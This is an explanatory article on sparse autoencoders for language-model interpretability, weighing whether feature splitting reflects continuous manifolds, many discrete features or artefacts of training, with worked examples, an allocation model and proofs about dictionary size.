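# Does endless feature splitting in sparse autoencoders reveal continuous manifolds or a vast set of discrete features?

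## Sparse autoencoders, feature splitting and the two readings

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a larger one, to break that activity into many simple parts. Each part, or latent, is active on only a few inputs, and people can often describe what those inputs share, such as French text or mentions of tennis. Researchers choose the number of latents before training. When they choose a larger number, broad latents tend to be replaced by narrower ones, so one latent for mathematics may become several for algebra, geometry and so on. Larger autoencoders have kept producing narrower latents, and none so far has explained all of the activity.

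Feature splitting has two competing explanations. On the manifold reading, most of the narrow latents are pieces of a smaller number of continuous shapes, which a larger autoencoder divides more finely. On the discrete reading, the network holds a vast number of separate, specific features, and a larger autoencoder finds more of them. The training method may also produce much of the splitting by itself, whatever the network contains.

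### Activations as sums of directions

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a list of numbers for each token, usually a few thousand long. One can picture this list, called the activation, as a point in a space with one dimension for each number.

Most work on sparse autoencoders starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that an activation x is a weighted sum of fixed directions:

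x = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + z_M a_M

Each direction a_i belongs to one feature, something the network itself represents, and z_i is the strength of that feature on the input. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) gives the example of a headline about Novak Djokovic beating Rafael Nadal at Wimbledon. The network's activation on this headline should combine separate directions for tennis, each player, events in England, decisive victories and a few other features, while almost every other z_i is zero.

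That sparsity lets the number of features M exceed the number of dimensions d. With more features than dimensions, some of their directions must overlap, which researchers call superposition. Overlapping features interfere with one another when they are active together, but this seldom happens if features are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), gives the smallest case, in which two features share a single number. As both features become rarer, a decoder that sets negative values to zero recovers each of them almost perfectly, while a purely linear decoder always misses at least half of the variance.

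The hypothesis as usually stated combines two claims, as Chris Olah pointed out in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), a set of informal research notes. The first is that features behave linearly, meaning that they add together and that scaling a feature up makes it more intense. The second is that each feature is one-dimensional, so it corresponds to a single direction. Olah thought the first claim was much deeper. Without the second, a feature can occupy a plane or a larger subspace and take values along a curve inside it. Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, write this looser version as x = S₁f₁ + S₂f₂ + …, where S_i is a subspace and f_i is a vector within it. The two readings of splitting differ on how much of a network needs the looser version.

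### How the autoencoder works

Nobody knows the directions a_i in advance, so the autoencoder has to estimate them from a large sample of activations. It has N latents (N is its width, or dictionary size) and works in two steps:

h = σ(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec h + b_dec

The first step, the encoder, turns the activation x into a list h of N strengths. The function σ sets most of them to zero. The decoder then multiplies each remaining strength by that latent's own direction, a column of W_dec, and adds up the results to get the reconstruction x̂. The b terms are constant offsets. Training adjusts all these numbers to make the following loss small:

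loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ·S(h)

The first term is the squared reconstruction error, and the second penalises activity, with weight λ. Early autoencoders used a ReLU for σ, which replaces negative values with zero, and penalised the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty). A TopK autoencoder needs no penalty, because it keeps the k largest strengths and zeroes the rest. A JumpReLU autoencoder zeroes every value below a learned threshold and penalises the count of active latents. The average of that count over many inputs is L0, the usual measure of sparsity.

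In a toy example with two dimensions, three latents and k = 1, the latents point along (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the encoder uses the same directions, and the offsets are zero. The activation (1.2, 1.6) gives strengths of 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. Only the third latent is kept, and 2.0 × (0.6, 0.8) reproduces the input exactly. The activation (2, 0.5) gives strengths of 2.0, 0.5 and 1.6. Only the first latent is kept, so the reconstruction is (2, 0) and the squared error is 0.25, about 6 per cent of the activation's squared length.

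A fourth latent along (2, 0.5) would remove that error, and a wider autoencoder might well learn one. The point (2, 0.5) could be a separate feature of the network, one position on a curve that passes through many such points, or the sum of two features that the autoencoder already has, at strengths 2 and 0.5. The new latent lowers the loss in all three cases, so we cannot tell from its appearance which case holds.

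### Feature splitting and dark matter

Bricken, Templeton and colleagues at Anthropic first reported feature splitting in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). Feature splitting occurs when several more specific latents replace a single latent as the autoencoder gets wider. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on 8 billion activations from the 512 neurons of a one-layer language model. In the autoencoder with 512 latents, one latent responded to base64, a scheme for writing binary data as letters and digits. Three latents responded to base64 in the autoencoder with 4,096, and many more did in the one with 16,384.

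Of the three base64 latents at the middle width, one responded mostly to letters and another mostly to digits. The third seemed to follow no rule until the researchers decoded the strings it responded to and found ordinary text. The letter and digit latents raised the probability of nearly the same next tokens, except that the digit latent gave much less weight to further digits. Bricken and colleagues attributed this to the tokeniser, which would have merged two neighbouring digits into one token. Splits of the word "the" by subject matter also corresponded to different predictions. A latent for "the" in abstract algebra raised the probability of "quotient" and "subgroup", and one for machine learning raised that of "dataset" and "classifier". So at least some splits follow distinctions that affect the model's output. The splits did not form a neat tree, because latents at one width could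 both split and merge at the next.

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an autoencoder of unlimited width would return an ideal set of "true features". Many of these would lie in tight clusters, and a small autoencoder would summarize each cluster with one latent. This is the discrete reading, but they also suggested that features may form higher-dimensional manifolds, which might explain the continued splitting. In that case, they add, the correct number of features may not be a well-posed question.

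Widening an autoencoder also reduces its error, though so far never to zero. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) uses "dark matter" for the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. They studied it because Gao and colleagues had found that error falls with width along a power law plus a constant. The constant is an error floor, the error that would remain at unlimited width for a given sparsity level if the fitted law held. Earlier that year, Olah had used "dark matter" differently, for features so rare that no practical autoencoder would find them.

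### Continuous shapes or separate features

Suppose a network represents the year of an event as a position along a curve. A small autoencoder might cover the curve with one latent per century, a larger one with a latent per decade, and a still larger one with a latent per year or season. Each latent would look like a sensible concept, but the network would have only one feature, a feature manifold, which the latents would be tiling. Days of the week are a less obvious case, since there are only seven names. Olah proposed looking at what lies between them. If the network represents "midnight on Tuesday" as a point between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for a continuous representation.

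A circle of radius one shows why tiling can go on for so long. With one active latent per input and four latents at right angles, the reconstruction loses half of the squared length at the worst-placed points on the circle. With eight evenly spaced latents it loses about 15 per cent, and with sixteen about 4 per cent, and adding more would always reduce the error further. Michaud and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on such a circle and found that the loss kept falling slowly as dozens of latents divided up the circle.

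A sparse autoencoder can also represent a manifold without tiling it. If two latents may be active at once, the four latents at right angles reconstruct every point of the circle exactly, so adding more does not improve the reconstruction. In this approach, called subspace capture, a small fixed group of latents spans the space that the manifold lies in. A network with many manifolds may therefore cause little splitting, and Michaud and colleagues leave open whether large-scale tiling happens in real networks.

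Towns and species fit the discrete reading more naturally. A model that can answer questions about both Leeds and Lyon needs something specific to each, and no series of intermediate towns connects them. A small autoencoder may have room only for a "European city" latent. Larger ones learn latents for individual cities, starting with those most common in the data. Peng and colleagues state this view most precisely. In their theory, every activation is a sparse sum of atoms, which are basic features that each have one direction and are not mixtures of others. They predict that latents for common atoms persist as the width grows, and that a broad latent that disappears at an intermediate width returns at a larger one. Their tests include hierarchies of places and of species.

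The two readings overlap. Bricken and colleagues note that a set of features that are often active together can fill out a region that looks like a manifold, and Olah observes that a manifold is an infinite, continuous collection of one-dimensional features. The readings differ on whether some of those directions are special to the network. On the discrete reading, the network has a definite list of features, and "Lyon" is one of them. If the network instead represents years along a curve, the direction for 1943 is no more a feature than the direction for the middle of 1943.

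### The network that draws animals

Lucius Bushnaq used a thought experiment to argue against reading latents as features. It appears in a comment on the forum dialogue *How useful is mechanistic interpretability?* (2023), by ryan_greenblatt, Nanda and colleagues. He imagined a network that draws animals on request. Its first thirty layers work out what the user wants and summarise it in fifty continuous variables, such as furriness, size and tail length. The next thirty layers draw a shape from those variables. Bushnaq guessed that a sparse autoencoder trained on the later layers, over requests for many kinds of animal, would find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant". A wider autoencoder would also find a latent for "fat giraffe".

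Yet the drawing layers don't use the concept of a giraffe. If someone sets the fifty variables by hand to values that suit a unicorn, the network draws a unicorn, even if its training data contained none. Bushnaq concludes that the latents describe regularities in the data, which a sparse code picks out well. The variables that a network computes with may be few and nearly always active, and the autoencoder's penalty on activity discourages it from learning variables like that.

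The forum user nostalgebraist replied that the animal network is a poor analogy for a language model, which performs a huge number of tasks but only about one at a time. Even if each task used fifty dense variables, those variables would be sparse across all text. An autoencoder with a limited number of latents might then learn fifty for drawing animals rather than a thousand for individual animals, because all the other tasks need latents too. This reply is good for an autoencoder of modest size, but it weakens as the width grows, because latents are then no longer scarce, and the narrowest latents appear in very wide autoencoders.

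Sam Marks, another commenter, described an experiment that tested whether latents merely mirror the data. With Aaron Mueller and David Bau, he scrambled the weights of Pythia-70m, a small language model, and trained autoencoders on the result. The latents looked bad, as the most interesting ones responded to single tokens and most were active on more than a tenth of the text with no visible pattern. Automated scores are less reassuring. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that common measures of autoencoder quality often fail to distinguish a trained Pythia model from a random one. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a latent matches a feature. Marks's comparison does not resolve the animal case either, because a trained animal-drawing network would yield clearly better latents than a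 scrambled one and still compute with its fifty variables.

### Splitting as a product of training

The loss can also create specific latents where the network has neither a curve nor a long list of features. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) shows how this happens when features form a hierarchy. In its example, a network has one feature for "starts with S" and another for the word "short", which never occurs without the first. A faithful autoencoder would activate both latents on "short". If the two directions are at right angles and each feature has strength 1, the L1 penalty is 2. A single latent that points halfway between the two directions can reconstruct the same activation at strength √2, which lowers the penalty to about 1.41, so training favours the single latent.

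The general latent then stops activating on "short" but still activates on most other words that start with S. This is called absorption, where a more specific latent replaces a general one on some inputs. Chanin and colleagues reproduced it in a toy model with four known features. The autoencoder recovered all four when they occurred independently, but absorption appeared when one feature occurred only alongside another. They also proved that absorption lowers the loss in this setting and found it in every language-model autoencoder they tested.

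An autoencoder can also use fewer active latents by giving combinations of features their own latents, even when the features form no hierarchy. For example, a network might have a hundred features for common words and another hundred for subject areas. The autoencoder could represent "the" in a physics text with two latents, or with one latent for the pair. Giving each pair its own latent could turn two hundred features into as many as ten thousand latents. Bricken and colleagues considered this explanation for their many versions of "the" and acknowledged that the L1 penalty might push too far towards sparsity. They still expected some of the pairs to be real features, because a network with a dedicated feature for "the" in physics can make sharper predictions than one that adds separate contributions from the word and the subject.

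The three accounts lead to different expectations:

| | Manifold reading | Discrete reading | Product of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do old latents persist at larger widths? | No, narrower tiles replace them | Yes for common features, and lost broad latents return | Broad latents remain but develop gaps |
| Do sibling latents lie along a curve? | Yes, in a meaningful order | No, though they may form a cluster | No, they share the direction of a parent or component |
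| Does error level off as width grows? | It falls slowly, and may seem to level off if the manifold has many dimensions | It keeps falling as the autoencoder finds rarer features | Absorption by itself leaves no error |
| Do intermediate values mean anything to the network? | Yes, they are further values of the same feature | No, they are at most mixtures | Only as sums of the underlying features |

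Persistence can also occur with manifolds, if a few latents capture the whole subspace. Error is the least informative of these tests, because fine tiling and a long tail of rare features can both make it decline slowly and steadily. The last row comes closest to testing the point in dispute, but it requires changing activations inside the network and observing how later layers respond.

Some safety researchers hope to list all of a model's features and check the list for dangerous ones, such as a feature for deceiving the user. If the discrete reading is right, such a list exists, but it may be enormous, and autoencoders would find a rarely active dangerous feature among the last. If the manifold reading is right, a list of latents is the wrong kind of inventory, because thousands of entries might describe one shape, and the dangerous condition might be a region of that shape or a combination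 of values that never came up in the data. Absorption would also make the list less reliable, since a latent that seems to track deception could be inactive when a more specific latent has taken its place.

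## A model of how latents are divided between manifolds and rare features

Extra latents can lower an autoencoder's loss by tiling a common manifold more finely or by representing rare features that a narrower autoencoder had no room for. Michaud and colleagues worked out when each use lowers the loss more. They adapted a calculation that Brill used in *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) to explain why the error of neural networks falls as a power law in their size.

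In Brill's account, a dataset consists of many separate clusters, a few large and most small, and a network has to learn a different function on each. The network has limited capacity, and each further unit given to a cluster helps less than the one before. The largest cluster therefore gets capacity first, and the next largest gets some once another unit would help more there than on the largest. Brill tried 2,000 random ways of dividing 500 units among simulated clusters, and the best matched the division he had derived. Michaud and colleagues replaced the clusters with features and the capacity with latents.

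### From the training loss to a budget

The model assumes that each latent is active only when one particular feature is active, that the latent's direction lies in that feature's subspace, and that the subspaces of different features are orthogonal.

Under these assumptions the loss splits into separate terms, one for each feature. The sparsity penalty splits because every active latent belongs to exactly one feature. The reconstruction error splits because the errors on different features are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up by Pythagoras's theorem. If feature i is present on a fraction p_i of inputs and has n_i latents, the average loss is

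p₁L₁(n₁) + p₂L₂(n₂) + p₃L₃(n₃) + …

where L_i(n_i) is the lowest loss that n_i latents can achieve on feature i alone. The n_i must add up to the width N. Training the autoencoder has become a budgeting problem, in which the only choice is how many latents to give each feature.

Real networks violate these assumptions. Superposition makes features overlap, so their subspaces can't all be at right angles. Absorption violates the assumption that each latent reconstructs only one feature, since the latent for "short" also reconstructs part of the "starts with S" feature. Michaud and colleagues acknowledge both problems and accept the assumptions "for the sake of expedience".

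### When every feature is discrete

Suppose first that there are no manifolds, and that each feature has one direction and a strength of 1 whenever it is present. Each time a feature appears, it adds 1 to the loss if it has no latent, and only the penalty λ if it has one. A second latent for the same feature would not reduce the loss further. The loss is therefore lowest when the N most frequent features get one latent each, so the number of features discovered, D, equals N. Widening the autoencoder adds the next most frequent features, which is also the order that Peng and colleagues predict for atoms.

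Michaud and colleagues derive a scaling law from this by assuming that frequency falls with rank as a power law, p_i ∝ i^(−s). With s = 1, the hundredth most common feature occurs a hundredth as often as the most common one. Word frequencies roughly follow this pattern, so *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a generator of artificial test data for autoencoders, uses power-law frequencies by default. The remaining loss comes from features beyond rank N and shrinks in proportion to N^(−(s−1)). With s = 1.5, an autoencoder ten times as wide leaves about a third as much of this loss. So the smooth power law in width that researchers observe can arise without any manifolds.

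### Two regimes when features are manifolds

Now suppose every feature is a manifold, and n latents reduce the loss on each one to n^(−β). If β is large, a few latents remove nearly all of the loss. If β = 0.05, ten times as many latents lower the loss by only 11 per cent, but adding more always lowers it further.

At the best allocation, moving one latent from any manifold to any other must gain nothing. The value of the last latent, β·p_i·n_i^(−(1+β)), therefore has to be the same on every manifold that has latents. Solving for n_i gives

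n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)) ∝ i^(−s/(1+β))

The number of latents per manifold declines with rank until it reaches one, and manifolds beyond that rank get none. This cutoff rank depends on whether the exponent s/(1+β) is below or above 1.

If β is above s − 1, the exponent is below 1 and the allocation declines slowly, so most of the latents are far down the list and D grows in proportion to N. The loss falls as N^(−(s−1)), as it did with discrete features.

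If β is below s − 1, the allocation declines so steeply that the few most common manifolds take up a fixed share of the latents at any width. The number of discovered features grows only as N^((1+β)/s), and the loss falls as N^(−β). Michaud and colleagues call this regime pathological because the ratio of discovered features to latents tends to zero.

If s = 1.5 and β = 0.05, the growth exponent is 1.05/1.5 = 0.7. Since 10^0.7 is about 5, an SAE ten times as wide finds about five times as many features. With a million latents, the most common manifold alone receives about a third of them, and the SAE reaches only about 7,500 manifolds in total. With ten million latents, it reaches about 37,500.

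The change between the regimes is gradual. Brill also worked out that when the two exponents nearly match, the number of latents per discovered feature grows only with the logarithm of the width. In that case, an autoencoder with about ten million latents would still discover eight to nine times as many features as one with a million.

Most latents can be tiles even in the better-behaved regime, where the fraction of latents that reach a new feature settles at 1 − s/(1+β). With s = 1.2 and β = 0.5, that fraction is 20 per cent, so the number of features discovered grows in proportion to the width while four latents in five are additional tiles. We can use the threshold to predict whether rare features get crowded out as autoencoders grow, but not whether most latents are tiles, which is closer to the point in dispute between the two readings of feature splitting.

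### One manifold among discrete features

A network could also have a few manifolds among a great many discrete features. Michaud and colleagues simulated an extreme case, in which only the most common feature was a manifold and s = 1.5. When β was far below s − 1, an autoencoder with 100 million latents used 97 million of them on the manifold and found only 3 million features.

One can check this result by hand. If the manifold has n latents and the discrete features have the rest, the allocation is in balance when another tile is worth as much as the next discrete feature:

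β·n^(−(1+β)) = D^(−s)

With β = 0.05 and 100 million latents, this gives about 2.9 million features. By the same equation, the share of latents that represent a feature of their own would fall as the autoencoder gets wider, from about a third at a width of 10,000 to about a ninth at a million and 3 per cent at 100 million. Results from small autoencoders would therefore give little indication of how severe the problem becomes at larger widths.

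The model describes the allocation that is best for the loss, which training may not reach. Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) provide a rough check in *Position*, a paper on whether repeated training runs find the same latents. They trained a TopK autoencoder with only 80 latents on 800 synthetic discrete features, grouped into ten clusters of 80, with some clusters much more common than others. The number of latents that a cluster received grew as its frequency to the power 1.4. In the formula for manifolds, that power is 1/(1+β), which can't exceed 1. The rule for discrete features fits no better, since it would assign all 80 latents to the most common cluster, while the fitted power assigns that cluster about 38. The features had random directions, so the right-angle assumption also failed, and it is hard to tell whether that or imperfect training caused the mismatch. In either case,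 a real autoencoder's allocation could differ noticeably from the model's.

### Circles and hollow spheres

The value of β depends on the shape of the manifold. Michaud and colleagues measured β by training autoencoders on one artificial manifold at a time and increasing the number of latents. They used ReLU autoencoders with an L1 penalty of weight λ = 0.1.

Four latents at right angles already reconstruct a circle of radius one exactly, so tiling it with dozens of latents helps only by lowering the penalty. A point halfway between two of the four directions needs two latents at a strength of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41, and the average total around the circle is 1.27. A latent that points straight at the input needs a strength of only 1. Tiling brings the average down from 1.27 towards 1, a modest reduction that still lowers the training loss.

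Adding latents can reduce the loss more when the manifold has more dimensions. On the surface of a sphere in eight dimensions, latents along the axes need an average total strength of 2.33, and covering the surface closely takes far more than a few dozen directions. Consistent with this, the loss on the higher-dimensional hollow spheres was still falling at 10,000 latents in the experiments. For spheres of dimension 6 to 8, the slope between 100 and 10,000 latents gave a β of roughly 0.05, meaning that a hundred times as many latents lowered the loss by about a fifth. Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Wall*, likewise found on 150 artificial manifolds that the number of intrinsic dimensions governs how fast error falls with width.

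A β of 0.05 is probably too low for the allocation model. At this penalty weight, no set of latents can bring the loss on a point of length one below about 0.1, because some latent has to be active. The allocation depends only on the part of the loss that further latents can remove, and that part falls faster than the total. For instance, if the total fell from 0.20 to 0.16, the removable part would fall from about 0.10 to 0.06, which corresponds to a β of about 0.1. The lower limit also means that the power law can't continue indefinitely. A hollow sphere could take up a huge number of latents, but at some width its loss would be close to the limit, and new latents would reduce the loss more by representing rarer features.

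### The early plateau when intensity varies

Every point on a hollow sphere is the same distance from the centre, which in a network would mean that the feature always occurs at the same intensity. Michaud and colleagues repeated the experiment with points whose distance from the centre varied between 0.5 and 2. Tiling stopped almost at once, and the loss levelled off at about two latents per dimension. An eight-dimensional manifold would therefore need about 16 latents, and assigning it more in a wider autoencoder would barely reduce the loss.

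Capturing a subspace requires two latents per dimension. A latent's strength can't be negative, so each axis needs one latent for its positive direction and one for its negative direction. JumpReLU autoencoders, which Michaud and colleagues trained with a different sparsity penalty, levelled off at the same point.

A likely reason is the activation rule these autoencoders use. A ReLU or JumpReLU latent switches on when the input's projection onto its encoder direction exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.9. On a circle of radius 1, the latent covers 26 degrees to either side of its direction, which makes it a reasonable tile. At radius 2 it covers 63 degrees to either side, and at radius 0.5 it never switches on. A fixed threshold therefore can't produce tiles of the same angular width at every intensity.

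If this explanation is right, the plateau may not occur in TopK autoencoders. These keep only the latents that respond most strongly, and without offsets, scaling the input doesn't change the ranking. A TopK latent could therefore cover the same narrow region at every intensity. Michaud and colleagues report the sphere experiments only for ReLU and JumpReLU.

They call the plateau probably the strongest argument against manifolds using up the latents, because it is more realistic for intensity to vary. Chris Olah of Anthropic had argued that this variation follows from linearity. If scaling a feature up makes it more intense, then every point on a feature manifold extends into a ray from the origin, and a change in meaning is a change in angle. Such a manifold fills a cone, whereas a hollow sphere has only one point on each ray. Michaud and colleagues add that intensity did vary in the circular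 features, such as days of the week, that *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) found in language models.

That earlier paper predicted that an autoencoder would probably learn many latents for a two-dimensional feature instead of reaching a plateau. Engels and his co-authors argued that the sparsity penalty would discourage it from using just two latents, since both would have to be active together. The later experiments support this prediction for a circle of fixed radius but not for one whose intensity varies.

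The plateau result leaves two gaps. First, each experiment involved only one manifold at a time. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) studied mixtures of manifolds and real language models, and found a fragmented combination of subspace capture and tiling. Second, as Michaud and colleagues point out, manifolds may ripple. A curve has one intrinsic dimension but can bend through a hundred dimensions of the activation space. Olah suggested that networks may bend manifolds this way because it keeps neighbouring points distinguishable. Capturing all hundred dimensions would take about 200 latents, many of them active at once, and the sparsity penalty might then make tiling the lower-loss solution again.

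### How quickly feature frequencies fall

The other number in the model is s. Nobody can observe the frequencies of a network's true features, so Michaud and colleagues used the frequencies of latents instead. They sorted the latents of two autoencoders from Gemma Scope, a public collection trained on Google's Gemma 2 language models, by how often they were active. On a plot with logarithmic axes, the frequencies between ranks 100 and 10,000 fell with a slope of −0.74 for the autoencoder with 16,000 latents and −0.57 for the one with 32,000.

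They concluded that α, their symbol for s − 1, would be about 0.5 to 0.7 if each latent matched one feature. This doesn't follow from their definition of the frequencies, p_i ∝ i^(−(1+α)), which makes the slope −(1+α). The measured slopes of −0.57 and −0.74 therefore give α = −0.43 and −0.26, or s = 0.57 and 0.74. Their conclusion implies an s of about 1.5 to 1.7.

The correction reverses the conclusion drawn from these slopes. With α at 0.5 to 0.7 and β near 0.05, autoencoders would be well inside the pathological regime if their manifolds were like hollow spheres, but with s below 1, any positive β puts them outside it. The number of features discovered would then grow in proportion to the width. Under the formula for the all-manifold case, however, only 30 to 46 per cent of latents would each represent a new feature, and the rest would be additional tiles.

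However, the corrected values can't describe the whole list of features. The frequencies p_i add up to the average number of features present on an input. If s is 1 or less, that sum grows without limit as the list gets longer, so either the frequencies must fall faster further down the list or the list must end. This is why the derivation assumes a positive α. The regime at large widths depends on the rare features far down the list, and a slope measured between ranks 100 and 10,000 contains little information about them.

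Peter and Søgaard (2025), in *Empirical Evaluation of Progressive Coding for Sparse Autoencoders*, found a steeper tail. They measured activation frequencies in three TopK autoencoders, with about 16,000 to 65,000 latents, on 100,000 held-out tokens. The slopes in the middle of the range lay between −1.00 and −1.20, and the rarest latents fell off faster than any power law. Part of that drop may come from the sample size, since a latent active once in a million tokens would usually not show up. Their values for s lie on both sides of 1.05, the threshold for a β of 0.05.

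Michaud and colleagues also estimated s indirectly, though they call this estimate highly speculative. If features are the units that a language model acquires one by one as it grows, the rate at which the language model's error falls with size should equal s − 1. Published values for that rate include 0.07 and 0.34, which would put s at 1.07 or 1.34.

The table shows how much the division of latents depends on this number. It applies the balance equation to one manifold with β = 0.05 among discrete features, in an autoencoder with a million latents.

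| Source of the estimate | s | Latents that the manifold takes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope slopes, with the definition applied correctly | 0.57 to 0.74 | 100 to 1,000 |
| Slopes measured by Peter and Søgaard | 1.00 to 1.20 | 29,000 to 280,000 |
| Scaling of language models | 1.07 to 1.34 | 70,000 to 660,000 |
| Gemma Scope slopes, as Michaud and colleagues read them | 1.5 to 1.7 | 890,000 to 970,000 |

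The available estimates therefore allow a manifold to take anything from a negligible share of the latents to nearly all of them. Except for the estimate based on language-model scaling, they also share the weakness of treating latents as if they were features. Michaud and colleagues point out that absorption, latents for combinations of features, and tiling itself would all distort the frequencies. In both sets of measurements, the wider autoencoders had shallower slopes, which shouldn't happen if each latent simply matched one of the network's features, starting with the most common.

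Under the best allocation with β = 0.05, an autoencoder full of tiles should have a nearly flat frequency curve. A common manifold gets more tiles, so each tile is active on a smaller part of it, which nearly cancels the effect of the manifold being common. The tiles of a manifold a thousand times rarer than another would be active only about 1.4 times less often. In the Gemma Scope autoencoders, frequencies fell by a factor of about 14 to 30 between ranks 100 and 10,000. This is some evidence against tiling on the scale of the pathological regime, but it isn't decisive, because a manifold whose regions differ greatly in how often they occur would also have tiles of very different frequencies. Michaud and colleagues also checked whether neighbouring latents in Gemma Scope point in almost the same direction, as tiles should, and found few that do.

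They leave open which regime real autoencoders are in, because they know neither the true frequencies of features nor the shapes of real manifolds. The shapes probably matter more. If real manifolds vary in intensity and autoencoders capture them with two latents per dimension, each manifold uses a small, fixed number of latents, and the number of features discovered grows in proportion to the autoencoder's width, whatever the value of s.

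## Proofs about when a dictionary has to split a feature

The results of experiments on artificial manifolds depend on the activation rule and on how well training goes, but some splitting is unavoidable with any autoencoder. *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (Dalili and Mahdavi, 2026) proves that if a feature has more dimensions than the number of latents that may be active for it at once, an accurate dictionary (the list of directions in the decoder) needs many directions for that feature, however good the encoder is.

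### The covering bound

Take a single feature in a subspace of r dimensions, and suppose that all its points have length 1. At most k latents may be active on each point, and no point may have a reconstruction error above ε. If k is smaller than r, the number of directions n must satisfy

n ≥ C·(1/ε)^((r−k)/k)

where C depends on r, k and the feature's extent but not on ε. Once k reaches r, the bound no longer applies, because r directions at right angles reconstruct the feature exactly.

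The bound requires the feature to fill some patch of the sphere in its subspace, meaning that around at least one point it varies freely in every direction the sphere allows. The permitted error must also be small compared with that patch.

The proof compares areas. Any k directions span a flat slice through the origin, and the points of the sphere within ε of that slice form a thin band whose share of the sphere's area shrinks in proportion to ε^(r−k). With n directions there are at most k·n^k slices, and their bands together must cover the patch. So n^k·ε^(r−k) can't fall below some constant, and taking the k-th root gives the bound.

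For a feature with eight dimensions, the sparsity limit makes an enormous difference:

| Active latents (k) | Exponent | Growth of the bound when the permitted error falls tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 10,000,000 times |
| 2 | 3 | 1,000 times |
| 4 | 1 | 10 times |
| 7 | 1/7 | 1.4 times |
| 8 | – | none: 8 latents give zero error |

These are growth rates. The bound doesn't give the actual number of latents, because C may be very small.

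Dalili and Mahdavi compared the case k = 1 with latents from GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They took an autoencoder's reconstructions of the parts of GPT-2's activations that concern days, months and years, and found that ten dimensions held 90 per cent of the variance. They then tried to match each reconstruction with a single latent from sets of increasing size. The largest error fell slowly, as the theory predicts. With ten dimensions, doubling the number of latents should lower it by only about 7 per cent. This is a weak test, because they fitted the height of the theoretical curve to the data and the real autoencoder could use several latents at once.

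### One or two active latents on a circle

The simplest case is a circle of radius 1 with a permitted error of 0.1, where only one latent may be active at a time. With n evenly spaced directions, the error is largest halfway between two neighbours, π/n radians from each, where it equals sin(π/n). This is 0.101 for 31 directions and 0.098 for 32, so the circle needs 32 latents. A permitted error of 0.01 would require 315 latents.

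If two latents may be active, three directions spaced 120 degrees apart are enough for zero error. Every point lies on or between two of them and is a sum of those two with strengths of zero or more. (Dalili and Mahdavi also allow negative strengths, which lowers the counts from 32 and 3 to 16 and 2.)

The circle is equally curved in both cases, so curvature alone can't force the splitting. A flat feature can also split. Suppose a network represents a location with two independent numbers, one for east–west and one for north–south. The values fill a plane, but an autoencoder with one active latent still needs 32 directions to keep the error below a tenth of each point's length. The sparsity limit forces splitting when it is lower than the number of dimensions the feature spans.

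The bound doesn't apply to curves, such as a line of years that bends through many dimensions, because a curve never fills a patch of a sphere in three or more dimensions and so fails the first condition. With one active latent, the number of latents a curve needs is roughly proportional to its length divided by the permitted error, however many dimensions it bends through. Making the error ten times smaller takes about ten times as many latents, far fewer than the bound requires for an eight-dimensional feature.

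It is also unclear how many latents a real autoencoder can use for each feature. Dalili and Mahdavi extend the bound to noisy inputs with several active features, but in that version k is the total number of latents active on an input. In an autoencoder with k = 64, the extended bound therefore applies only to features with more than 64 dimensions. Smaller features may still split if many features have to share the 64 active latents. In one of the paper's synthetic tests, lowering k from 64 to 32 raised the number of latents that carried most of a 16-dimensional feature from about 32 to about 650, while the number for a 4-dimensional feature stayed at about 8.

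### Why an L1 penalty favours extra directions

Autoencoders with an L1 penalty have no fixed limit on active latents, so the covering bound doesn't force them to split anything. But Dalili and Mahdavi prove that even if a dictionary already has r perpendicular directions that span the feature, adding any other direction within the same subspace still lowers the loss. The proof assumes that the feature's points are spread evenly over a whole sphere, that λ is below 1/√r, and that each input gets the best possible strengths.

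On the circle, the point halfway between two latents at right angles needs a strength of 0.71 from each. With λ = 0.1 and the squared error halved, as in the paper, the penalty reduces both strengths to 0.61, and the loss is 0.131. A new latent in the exact direction of this point has a strength of 0.9 and a loss of 0.095, which is 28 per cent lower.

The same paper covers the case where spare latents duplicate existing ones. Turning a duplicate even slightly towards the middle of the feature lowers the loss, so a dictionary of duplicates is not a local optimum. This is a reason to expect a wider autoencoder to spread its spare latents over the feature. The paper doesn't extend the result to TopK, which doesn't penalise activation strength. As a remedy, it proposes an autoencoder whose units are small groups of directions.

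The argument also holds when the feature's intensity varies. Yet the ReLU autoencoders that Michaud and colleagues trained on such features stopped at about two latents per dimension. This is probably because ReLU latents have fixed thresholds, while the proof assumes that the best strengths are chosen separately for each input.

### When a small group of latents is enough

Bhalla and colleagues prove a theorem about the opposite outcome, subspace capture. Suppose a manifold lies in a flat subspace of k dimensions, which may be shifted away from the origin, and that k latents in the dictionary span it. Suppose also that the dictionary is incoherent, meaning that the cosine between any two of its directions lies between −μ and μ, with

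μ < 1/(2k−1)

If the autoencoder reconstructs every point of the manifold to within some error, an idealised method of choosing strengths can reconstruct each point from those k latents alone, to within a constant times that error. The constant grows without limit as μ approaches 1/(2k−1).

Incoherence stops other latents from replacing the group of k latents. If all other directions are nearly at right angles to the group, a sparse combination can match a point of the manifold only by putting almost all its weight on those k latents. The condition is demanding, since every pair of directions in the dictionary must be at least 70.5 degrees apart for a plane and 87 degrees apart for ten dimensions.

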